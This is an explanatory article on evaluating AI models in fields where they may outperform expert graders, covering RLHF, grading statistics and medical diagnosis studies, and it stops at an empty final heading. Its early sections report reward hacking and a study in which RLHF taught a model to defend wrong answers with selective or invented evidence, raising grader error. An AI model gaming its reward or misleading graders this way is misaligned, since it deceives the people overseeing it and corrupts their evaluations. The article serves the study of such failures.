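# Fields where AI models outperform the specialists who evaluate them

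## Grading answers better than one's own

Specialists were long the obvious choice to grade a large language model's work. A physician would grade a diagnosis, an experienced programmer would grade code, and a mathematician would grade a proof, because each knew the subject better than the model did. In several fields that is no longer a safe assumption. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes current models as rivalling the best humans wherever a program can verify the answer, and comparisons with physicians on written cases suggest something similar.

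Whether a model produces better answers than specialists is a separate question from whether specialists can still tell a better answer from a worse one. A physician who missed a diagnosis may recognise it at once when a model proposes it, but she may be unable to choose between two plausible treatment plans that are both better than what she would have written.

### Why the grader's level matters

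People grade models' answers to measure the models and, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual steps. Developers first tune a model on example answers written by people. People then choose the answer they prefer from pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. An algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn high predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The method uses comparisons partly because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

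Many public rankings of models use the same kind of comparison, with people or other models voting between two answers to one prompt. Graders' mistakes can therefore affect both the published score and the model itself. The effect on training is more troubling, because a reward model can be accurate on average and still overrate certain answers, and optimisation tends to find those answers, a problem known as reward hacking. The kind of mistake also matters. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

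In mathematics and programming, developers can partly avoid the problem by having software check the model's answers and rewarding the model based on the results. Liu and colleagues regard such rewards as a complement to human feedback, because they apply only where someone can verify the output objectively, and even there they capture a narrow idea of quality. Training for creative writing or experimental design still relies heavily on labels from human experts or ratings from other models.

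### Producing, checking and ranking

Grading can draw on three abilities. The first is producing a good answer oneself. The second is checking an answer against a reference answer, such as a confirmed diagnosis, or against rules that define a correct answer. The third is judging which of two answers is better from the answers alone.

Sudoku shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to produce one. The solver must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. An adult can spend an evening on a hard puzzle without solving it. A child who could never have solved it can check a finished grid with 27 short inspections (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes), after confirming that the printed digits haven't been changed. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, counts sudoku among the prime examples of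 tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve. However, nobody has proved that such gaps are unavoidable. Inference's *When Existence Is Inefficient* explains that the question of whether discovery is harder than verification underlies P versus NP, one of the biggest open problems in computer science.

Reference material can make up for a grader's missing expertise. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about statutes, two authors graded a model's answers with the official answer and the relevant legal documents next to each question. They judged that grading reliably under those conditions did not require specialist legal training.

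Checking answers without a reference can fail badly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 35 people to assess answers to questions about long passages, allowing three minutes for each. The model chose one of two options and wrote an argument for its choice. The graders could consult the passage but not the researchers' answer key, which readers without a time limit had established. After RLHF with a reward model built for this task, graders approved the model's answers 6 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. The graders' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. On questions the model got wrong both times, graders accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model had learned to defend wrong choices with selective or invented evidence.

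The models in that experiment were small even for 2024, and the graders were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students working under time limits. A specialist with more time would presumably do better. Still, every grader had the passage, and a persuasive argument was enough to make many of them accept an answer the passage did not support.

Ranking work without a reference is hard for specialists too. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real work tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked two or more pieces of work and agreed with one another 71% of the time.

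A critic can help a weaker model grade a stronger one. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In one pairing, the judge could solve 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone, while the model under review could solve 62.5%. Adding a critic as strong as the model under review improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, mainly because the judge stopped endorsing wrong answers. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its criticism as a claim to verify. The study covered only five pairings, and every task had a checkable answer, so it is unclear how much of this applies to essays or medical advice. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes an even less demanding role for the weaker model, which comments on a stronger model's answers without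 supplying a solution, a preference or a verdict. The stronger model then learns to reproduce the behaviour that the comments prompt.

### Blind grading, rubrics and agreement

Knowing who wrote an answer can sway a grader, so careful studies use blind grading, in which graders aren't told whether a person or a model wrote it. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, has practitioners see human and model work in random order with the source hidden. At least two people grade each task, and a third settles disputes. A grader may still recognise a model by its style.

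Many studies also give graders a rubric, a written list of criteria with points, to break the grading of an open-ended answer into smaller decisions. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, three experts marked each criterion pass or fail and gave written reasons. Pairs of experts agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with 71% in *GDPval*. However, the tasks differed, and passing or failing one criterion is a much smaller judgment than choosing between two whole reports.

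How much should anyone read into such percentages? Inter-rater agreement, the rate at which independent graders give the same answer the same score, can look impressive when the graders share little beyond a habit of saying yes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that graders reached with the agreement that chance alone would produce given how often each of them uses each label:

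kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance predicts, and a negative value means less. Suppose two graders read the same 100 answers, each call 90 of them good, and agree on 86.

| | Grader B: good | Grader B: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A: good | 83 | 7 |
| Grader A: bad | 7 | 3 |

If the two graders had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "good" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and on "bad" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Kappa is low because, as the table shows, grader B accepted seven of the ten answers that grader A called bad. If each grader had instead called half of the answers good, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given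 a kappa of 0.72.

*AO Spine-DGOU Osteoporotic Fracture Classification System* uses a common convention for rating agreement among observers sorting spinal fractures, in which values between 0.2 and 0.4 count as fair and values above 0.8 as excellent. The two raters in *Beyond Case Law*, who could consult the official answers, reached 0.88. *EnterpriseVal* requires agreement of at least 0.6 for any measure that feeds into a decision. If agreement is lower, evaluators are to revise the rubric rather than the AI system, on the view that a scale people cannot apply consistently is faulty.

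Kappa measures how consistently graders agree, but graders who agree can all be wrong. The fracture study therefore reported agreement among observers separately from their accuracy against a gold standard. Where no gold standard exists, only agreement can be reported.

Researchers disagree about how far human judgment should serve as the standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that expert judgment is irreplaceable in fields such as diagnosis and legal reasoning, as long as the field has real regularities and gives practitioners the feedback they need to learn them. It adds that expertise is most reliable when turned into explicit, structured procedures, which supports using rubrics. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human annotations may, in some settings, no longer be a reliable ground truth, and that a model judge (a language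 model used as a grader) inherits the biases of the human labels it learned from. The feedback condition seems to be the important one here, because a physician who never learns how a patient fared has little chance to correct her own judgment.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose an experimenter knows which answer in each pair is better and wants to test whether a grader can tell. A grader guessing at random would pick the better answer half of the time. Over n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error around that 50% is about 1.96 × √(0.25 / n). To distinguish the grader from chance, the experimenter needs the grader's lead over 50% to be at least this large, which takes about 0.96 / (lead)² comparisons.

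A grader who picks the better answer 75% of the time has a lead of 0.25 and needs roughly 15 comparisons. A grader who is right 55% of the time needs about 384, and one who is right 51% of the time needs about 9,600. These are minimums, because a grader of the stated skill would pass the test only about half the time with exactly that many comparisons. An 80% chance of passing requires around twice as many. Experts in *GDPval* took more than an hour on average to grade a single comparison. At that pace, 384 comparisons take nearly ten working weeks, and 9,600 take almost five working years.

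As models improve, studies need more comparisons to show whether graders can identify the better answer. A small panel can do so quickly when one answer contains an obvious blunder. But when both answers are better than anything the graders would have written, they may pick the better one only a few percentage points more often than chance, and a study with fifty comparisons cannot distinguish so small an ability from guessing.

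More graders reduce random error, because one person's slips tend to cancel another's, but they don't reduce a bias that the graders share. If every physician on a panel favours longer answers, adding physicians only increases confidence in the same mistake. Model judges can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer as a fourth automatic judge on 73 of that judge's 84 most confident errors. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, three language models repeated another judge's wrong answers in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with about 27.5% expected if the errors were independent.

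*EnterpriseVal* recommends a correction that has the same limit. A model judge scores every output, people score a random sample, and the evaluators subtract the average difference between the two on that sample from the model judge's overall average. Even if the model judge is poor, the corrected figure is on average what human graders would have given the whole set, including any error those graders share.

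### What a test can register

Good graders can still fail to separate two systems when most answers already earn the highest score, a problem called a ceiling effect. If a rubric gives full marks for naming the right disease and ordering the right scan, an adequate answer and a brilliant one get the same score. Elasky and colleagues looked for tasks with clear right answers and found that most of the benchmarks they surveyed either were saturated, with models already near the maximum score, or had unreliable labels.

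Reference answers make grading much easier, but they introduce errors of their own. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a model judge receives the question, the reference and the candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate is correct according to the reference. If the reference is wrong, a correct answer that contradicts it is marked wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) finds that judges relying on an incomplete reference give low scores to correct answers it omits, and averaging over several judges cannot fix this. Without a reference, however, model judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit. In *Beyond Case Law*, the model judge was too strict even with a reference. Answers that it rejected but human raters accepted made up 10.8% of all answers, while those it accepted but the raters rejected made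 up only 0.9%. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but lacked detail.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. If a model reproduces a solution from memory, its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. Published medical cases and old contest problems are the obvious risks. Writing new problems is the simplest defence, but it takes specialists' time, and each set stays new only until someone publishes it.

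Each of these methods can fail in its own way, so the evidence on models and specialists comes from several kinds of study. In some, physicians and models answer the same cases, and blind graders judge the answers. Others test the graders, including how often physicians agree with one another. A third kind uses outcomes instead of graders' opinions, such as what happened to a patient or whether a forecast came true. Programming and mathematics contests use fixed scoring, and auditors have rechecked the tests and answer keys behind it. Research mathematics relies on expert referees and, increasingly, on proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal proof. Much professional work has no answer key, and the evidence there still depends largely on specialists ranking one piece of work against another.

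## Blind comparisons: physicians and models on the same cases

The simplest way to compare a model with physicians is to give both the same case and score their answers against a diagnosis that later evidence confirmed. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) ran six experiments along these lines on o1-preview and o1, two models that OpenAI released in late 2024. They no longer called the results superhuman in the revised version, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), which *Science* published in April 2026. They noted there that newer models had already replaced the one they mainly tested, and they expect those models to do at least as well, so the scores are best read as a record of how models performed in 2024.

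Only the last experiment, on emergency patients, was blind, and its graders scored human and model answers together. In most of the others, physicians on the research team graded only the model's answers, then compared its scores with those physicians had earned on the same cases in earlier studies. If the new graders were more generous than the old ones, the model would look better than it was. High agreement between the two new graders would not reveal this problem.

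### Five sets of written cases

The scores below come from the *Science* version. The kappas are weighted, so two graders who differ by one point count as partly agreeing.

| Test | o1-preview | Physicians | Kappa | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 published case conferences: right diagnosis on the list | 78.3% | Attempted 101 of the cases | 0.66 | Model ahead on those 101 |
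| 136 of the same cases: right next test | 87.5% | No scores | 0.26 | – |
| 20 virtual patients: perfect reasoning scores | 78 of 80 | Attending 28 of 80; resident 16 of 72 | 0.89 | Significant |
| 18 virtual patients: dangerous diagnoses named at triage | Median 92% | Similar | – | Not significant |
| 5 management cases | Median 89% | Median 34%; 41% with GPT-4 | 0.71 | Significant |
| 6 unreleased diagnostic cases | Median 97% | Median 74%; 76% with GPT-4 | 0.42 | Not significant |
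| 5 probability exercises | Close to GPT-4 | Much more varied | – | Model clearly better on one case |

The case conferences come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes difficult cases along with an expert's reasoning and the confirmed diagnosis. o1-preview read each case and wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings. Two physicians scored each list from 0 to 5, giving a 5 to any list that contained the exact diagnosis at any rank. In one case, an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix*, the model ranked anthrax first and the correct diagnosis third, and still received a 5. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases, well below the 78.3% in the table.

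The team checked for contamination by comparing the model's accuracy on cases published before its training data ended in October 2023 (79.8%) with its accuracy on later cases (73.5%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the test could have missed a sizeable benefit from memorised cases. The percentages are consistent with 109 earlier cases and 34 later ones, which would give the difference a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way.

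When the same model proposed the next test to order, the two graders agreed on 87% of its plans, but kappa was only 0.26 because most of the plans received the top score.

The 20 virtual patients come from a teaching programme. Graders scored the answers on R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning. o1-preview earned full marks on almost every answer, far more often than attending physicians (fully trained hospital doctors) or residents (doctors still in training). With scores this high, the scale would not show any further progress by the model. It also gives credit for written reasoning, and a physician who has reached the right conclusion may see little point in writing out every step.

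A harder measure from the same cases was how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those most dangerous to overlook, appeared on the list at triage. On this measure, o1-preview was not significantly better than attending physicians, residents or the older GPT-4.

The largest gap came from five cases about managing a patient's care, which physicians scored with rubrics that a panel of 25 experts had helped to develop. o1-preview's median score was 55 points above that of physicians using conventional resources. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the article, argues that this gap is not clear evidence that the model is superior. A rubric that awards points for each sensible step can create such a gap by itself, because a model that lists every step it can think of earns points that a physician who names only the next two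 does not.

Another problem is that there were only five management cases. The preprint scored one model answer per case and put the model's lead over physicians with conventional resources at between 31.7 and 66.3 points. The version in *Science* used three answers per case, and the interval narrowed to between 38.3 and 58.5 points. But extra answers to the same five cases are weak evidence of how the model would do on a sixth.

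The six diagnostic cases are the best protected against contamination, because researchers have kept them out of public circulation since a study of diagnostic software in the 1990s. The model scored about 20 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, but the 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 41 points (P = 0.055). With one answer to each of six cases, even a large difference may not be statistically significant. On these cases, the model outperformed physicians only in raw scores, although according to the abstract in *Science* it outperformed them in every experiment.

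Those physicians' scores may also reflect how well doctors recognise a better answer. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the unreleased cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, two points above physicians who could not, so access to it apparently helped them little. They may have read its answers and rejected them, or they may never have given it the full case. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

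In the probability exercises, the model estimated how likely a disease was before a test and after a positive or negative result. Earlier, 553 clinicians had answered the same questions, and an expert panel had derived reference probabilities from the medical literature. This experiment needed no graders, because the team could measure how far each estimate was from the reference. o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4 overall, but much better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians at estimating the chance of cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) after a test.

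### Emergency patients and the hidden author

For the blind experiment, the team randomly selected 80 patients admitted over two weeks through the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used each patient's record as it stood at three points: at triage, where a nurse judges how urgently the patient needs a doctor; after the emergency physician's evaluation; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending internal medicine physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists on the same scale from 0 to 5, where a 4 or 5 meant the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

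| Stage and version | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, preprint (79 patients) | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Triage, *Science* (76 patients) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician, preprint | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Emergency physician, *Science* | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission, preprint | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |
| Admission, *Science* | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

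According to the preprint, the team could not retrieve the data for one of the 80 patients, which left 79. The main text in *Science* has 76, with no reason given for the further drop. Removing the three cases hardly affects the comparison, since it raised every score by between one and three points. If nobody rescored the remaining cases, the percentages, converted into patient counts, imply that o1 and each physician had at most one correct list among the three at any stage.

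In the *Science* version, o1 was right about 51 of the 76 patients at triage, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, its lead over the better physician was only two patients. The differences were significant at the first two stages but not at the third. The model was therefore most useful when the record contained the least information. However, the comparison included only two physicians, both specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine, and a different pair might have done better or worse.

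The physicians and models also worked from notes that other clinicians had written. The triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes included the treating doctors' assessments and plans, so both groups had read much of the first opinion before giving a second.

To hide who wrote each list, the team reduced the answers to disease names. Software extracted the names, a language model spelled out the abbreviations, and only the top five were kept. An emergency physician compared 100 of the converted lists with the originals and found one error. Afterwards the graders guessed whether a person or a model had written each list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%.

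Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, and for most lists it probably did. But the first grader identified the author correctly for 15.2% of the lists. If that is a share of all lists, as it appears to be, this grader guessed on 16.4% of them and was right more than nine times in ten. The first grader may therefore have known or suspected the author before settling on a score for about one list in six. The second grader rarely guessed and was right only slightly more than half the time.

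The many "can't tell" answers concern only who wrote each list, not whether physicians could judge its quality. A list of five disease names has almost no style to identify its author, but a grader can still see at once that it omits the patient's actual disease.

According to the preprint's methods, the two graders had already read every patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis, which served as the reference answer. This hindsight made recognizing the right diagnosis much easier for them than for the physicians they scored, who, like the model, did not have it. Even so, the graders gave the same score to only 54% of the diagnosis lists (kappa 0.51) and settled their differences by discussion. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that o1 wrote better lists than two physicians early in an emergency visit, but it did not test whether a physician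 who doesn't yet know the diagnosis could pick the better list.

### Working up a case step by step

In all of these experiments, someone else had gathered the facts before the model began. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) made gathering them part of the task in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a Microsoft preprint. They turned 304 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences into interactive exercises. Each starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or model can then ask questions, order tests or give a single, final diagnosis.

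A language model called the gatekeeper holds the complete case file and answers the contestant's questions and test orders. It is supposed to release only what a real doctor could learn from each question or test, and to refuse vague requests. In early trials it replied "not available" when someone ordered a test that the original case did not mention, and the contestant could infer that the line of inquiry led nowhere. The team therefore changed the gatekeeper to invent a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

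A second model, the judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because either diagnosis would lead to largely the same treatment. "Bacterial endocarditis" could count as correct even if the published diagnosis also names the bacterium. To check the judge, Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 56 diagnoses from the company's most accurate system and 56 from human contestants. Agreement between the judge and the physicians was good, with a kappa of 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans'. They disagreed on five of the 112 diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the judge's score was too low.

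That pattern is reassuring, since a judge that is too strict is unlikely to have inflated the scores. The model judge in *Beyond Case Law* also rejected answers that people accepted. However, the validation was small, and the judge ran on OpenAI's o3, the same model that powered the most accurate diagnostic system. The judge had access to the published diagnosis, which limits the effect of any errors the two might share, but the physicians who checked the judge worked for the company whose system it was grading.

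The exercise also estimates the cost of each diagnosis. Every visit to the doctor costs $300, regardless of the number of questions. A language model converts each test order into the billing codes that American hospitals use, and the researchers take the prices from a large health system's 2023 list. The estimates are rough, but they penalise a physician or model that orders every scan available.

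Microsoft's own system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five roles in a simulated panel. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases. The second chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. The most accurate version runs several panels in parallel and has another panel choose among their conclusions.

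In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A standard model fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other costly tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered from the first round that the patient might have been exposed to a toxin in the hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, for a total of $795.

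With o3 as its model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 79.9% of the 304 cases correctly at about $2,400 each. The most accurate version reached 85.5% at $7,184. On its own, o3 reached 78.6% at $7,850. Much of the panel's benefit for a strong model was therefore the lower cost.

The human participants were 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted the 56 most recent cases and were right 19.9% of the time. The best physician reached 41%. They averaged less than 12 minutes per case. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because anyone searching for case details might have found the published case with its answer.

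### What reference works did for the physicians

The claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as physicians depends on that ban. In October 2026, *Science* published a new version of the study in which physicians could consult reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system scored 83.2% on the 304 journal cases, while generalist physicians scored 36.1%. It also reports that the system scored 80.3% on 325 emergency cases from the hospital database MIMIC-IV-ED, while physicians scored 46.8%. The Ukrainian outlet PSM's *ШІ Microsoft перевершив лікарів у тестах на діагностику* reports that physicians who worked on the journal cases without references scored 22%.

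| Version and cases | References allowed | Physicians | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint, journal cases | No | 19.9% | 79.9% to 85.5% |
| 2026 article, journal cases | No | 22% | 83.2% |
| 2026 article, journal cases | Yes | 36.1% | 83.2% |
| 2026 article, emergency cases | Yes | 46.8% | 80.3% |

With textbooks and the internet, physicians solved about 14 percentage points more of the journal cases. This cut the system's advantage from four times their accuracy to a little over twice, the comparison in Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. On the emergency cases, which were closer to ordinary hospital work, the system was about 1.7 times as accurate as the physicians. Its score barely moved across these rows, so the ratio changed because of how the physicians were working and which patients they saw.

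Even with references, a 47-point gap remains on the journal cases. That is too large to dismiss, but it is a gap between a system and generalists working alone. PSM points out that the study included no specialists and no teams of doctors. The preprint had already raised this issue, noting that a generalist would normally refer such a patient and that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases. It left open whether a model with both broad and deep knowledge should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital's physicians. The answer matters a good deal for deciding who could grade such a system, because a haematologist may well be able to assess a diagnosis of a rare blood disease that 21 generalists missed.

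The underlying models account for most of the lead over physicians. According to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the journal cases by itself with a short prompt. The panel added about four points and cut the estimated cost per case from $8,400 by around $3,000. It improved the accuracy of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, far more, from 46.4% to nearly 69%. The panel did not significantly improve accuracy or cost on the emergency cases.

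Both research programmes left out healthy people. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the journal's patients turned out to be well or to have a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often their system diagnoses a disease that isn't there. The newer emergency cases and the Boston experiment don't fill that gap, because both included only patients who were admitted to hospital. None of these scores measures a doctor's skill at sending people home safely. The two programmes are also not fully independent, because both use the same journal's case conferences and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is an author of both preprints.

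### Scoring answers to clinicians' questions

Clinicians often want a model's help with tasks that have no single correct diagnosis, such as planning a patient's care, drafting a document or reviewing research. In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a test built from such requests, together with a product called ChatGPT for Clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product, running on GPT-5.4, scored 59.0, while answers by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

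The test has 525 cases, which OpenAI selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and models. About a third come from red-teaming, in which physicians tried to expose a model's weaknesses, and the selection made the hardest conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been. Choosing cases where models struggle should, if anything, have put the models at a disadvantage, and it means that neither score estimates performance on a typical working day.

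Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case, as *InclusionMed* (2026), a later study that reuses the test, explains. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the formula. Each criterion carries positive points for something a good answer should contain or negative points for something it should avoid, and the score for a case is

score = points earned / total positive points available

The final score is the average over all 525 cases. Suppose a rubric offers 5, 3 and 2 points for three useful pieces of advice and deducts 4 for recommending an unsafe drug. An answer that includes the first two pieces of advice and also recommends the drug earns (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 40%. A short, safe answer with only the most important advice earns 50%. The physicians could therefore score 43.7 without being wrong more than half of the time. They may have left out things that the rubrics rewarded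 and that a model, which can easily produce a longer answer, would usually include. The official procedure adjusts scores for length, which should reduce the model's advantage but may not remove it.

OpenAI had an interest at every stage. It built the test, chose the cases, tested its own product and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers against the physicians' rubrics. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* also lists the results for other models. GPT-5.4 without the clinicians' product scored 48.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, almost the same as the physicians. xAI's Grok 4.2 scored 36.1, well below them.

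The choice of judge could have influenced these scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for TietAI, had two models score the same version of the company's medical system, MDIA, which competes with OpenAI's. GPT-5.4 gave it 61.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 67.7. MDIA runs on Gemini models, so the higher score came from a model in the same family. One comparison can't establish favouritism, but the same suspicion applies when GPT-5.4 grades a product built on GPT-5.4.

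They also found that scores depended on how much of the conversation the system received. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician asks a follow-up question. A common testing program passes on only the last message, so a system may receive a request for a table without the details of what it should contain. Passing on the whole conversation raised MDIA's score by 5 to 6 points. OpenAI has not documented which method it used to test its product for clinicians, and it published no confidence interval for the product's score.

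Either of these choices can change a score by more than the 4.4 points that separated plain GPT-5.4 from the physicians, so that lead is weak evidence. The 15-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians is harder to attribute to these choices, but the score still measures how closely an answer matches a physician's list of desirable contents, as graded by a model from ChatGPT's own developer.

### What a written record leaves out

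Critics of the Boston study have mostly accepted its measurements and objected to how others interpreted them. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praises the paper but calls the press release too optimistic for claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. He notes that the model gave second-opinion diagnoses and did not make real-time decisions or manage patients.

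Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this in their article. Their model received only text, whereas a doctor can also hear how distressed a patient sounds and look at the scans. Clinicians had tidied up several of the written case sets beforehand, which may make a model look better than it would on ordinary hospital records. The emergency records were unedited, but the authors note that emergency doctors are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs help first, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next. They call the experiment a proof of concept.

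Another result from the same month contrasts with the high scores of o1 and o1-preview for differential diagnosis. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarises a study in *JAMA Network Open* that tested 21 language models on standardised cases. They did relatively well on final diagnosis and management but consistently struggled with differential diagnosis. The results may differ partly because the studies defined a good list differently. In Boston, a list could earn full marks by containing the right disease, whatever else it omitted, so a model could score very well and still be unreliable at covering the other possibilities. When the researchers looked for the dangerous alternatives that a doctor must rule out, o1-preview had no significant lead.

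The Boston authors don't claim that better diagnoses on paper will lead to better care. One of them, quoted in *"Thinking" AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*, says that how and where to use these systems remains understudied and calls for rigorous trials with patients. Microsoft plans to test its system at Beth Israel Deaconess with consenting patients who also receive their usual treatment and to compare its recommendations with their doctors' decisions.

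## Studies of the graders: how far physicians and model judges agree

Two physicians graded the diagnosis lists in the Boston emergency study, and a different pair might have scored them differently. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) pooled the scores from seven published studies, including the Boston one, to examine how consistent such grading is. Its dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, holds 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers from 160 clinicians and nine models. Six of the seven studies had a first author who also co-wrote the preprint, so the dataset shows how one circle of researchers grades and may not represent the profession.

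### Agreement between physicians

For diagnosis lists, the team counted two scores as agreeing if they were at most one point apart on the 0-to-5 scale. For the other tasks, the two scores could differ by at most 10% of the maximum score. The kappas are again weighted, here by the square of the difference between two scores.

| Task | Scale | Physicians agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management cases | Separate rubric for each question | 95% | 0.90 |
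| Journal case conferences | 0 to 5 | 92% | 0.68 |
| Emergency patients | 0 to 5 | 88% | 0.66 |
| Virtual patients | 0 to 10 | 77% | 0.83 |
| Unreleased diagnostic cases | 0 to 19 | 67% | 0.92 |

Physicians agreed least often on the unreleased diagnostic cases, yet kappa was highest there. On a 19-point rubric, scores two points apart count as disagreement, but they barely lower kappa if good and bad answers get very different scores. The physicians apparently ranked the answers similarly, with scores that differed by a point or two.

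The 88% agreement for emergency patients is less reassuring than it looks because it includes scores that differ by one point, and one point can separate a correct list from an incorrect one. The Boston graders gave identical scores to only 54% of the lists.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task. Ten physicians marked short answers as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer in view. The questions came from flashcards that German medical students use, and each had one missing word or phrase to fill in. On the 200 questions that all ten graded, pairs of physicians still disagreed about roughly one answer in six (84.1% agreement, mean kappa 0.612).

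Agreement can be much lower for longer texts. In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (2026), five pathologists and three clinicians rated explanations that models had written. The study measured their consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

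ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance due to graders)

The highest intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single grader's ratings of any model was 0.138 among pathologists and 0.226 among clinicians. Averaging the ratings of several graders raises the ICC. If one grader's ICC is r, the average of k graders has an ICC of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.138, this gives 0.44 for the five pathologists, which matches the reported value. By the same formula, an ICC of 0.8 would take 25 pathologists.

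hitdoc, in *Medicine doesnt have a ground truth*, describes a similar problem in a comparison of AI tools that *Nature Medicine* published. Three of twelve clinicians scored each answer on a four-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two graders, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Agreement became respectable once the researchers reduced the four points to acceptable or unacceptable. Those clinicians could apparently identify a bad answer together, but they could not agree on how good an acceptable one was.

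### Where the disagreement comes from

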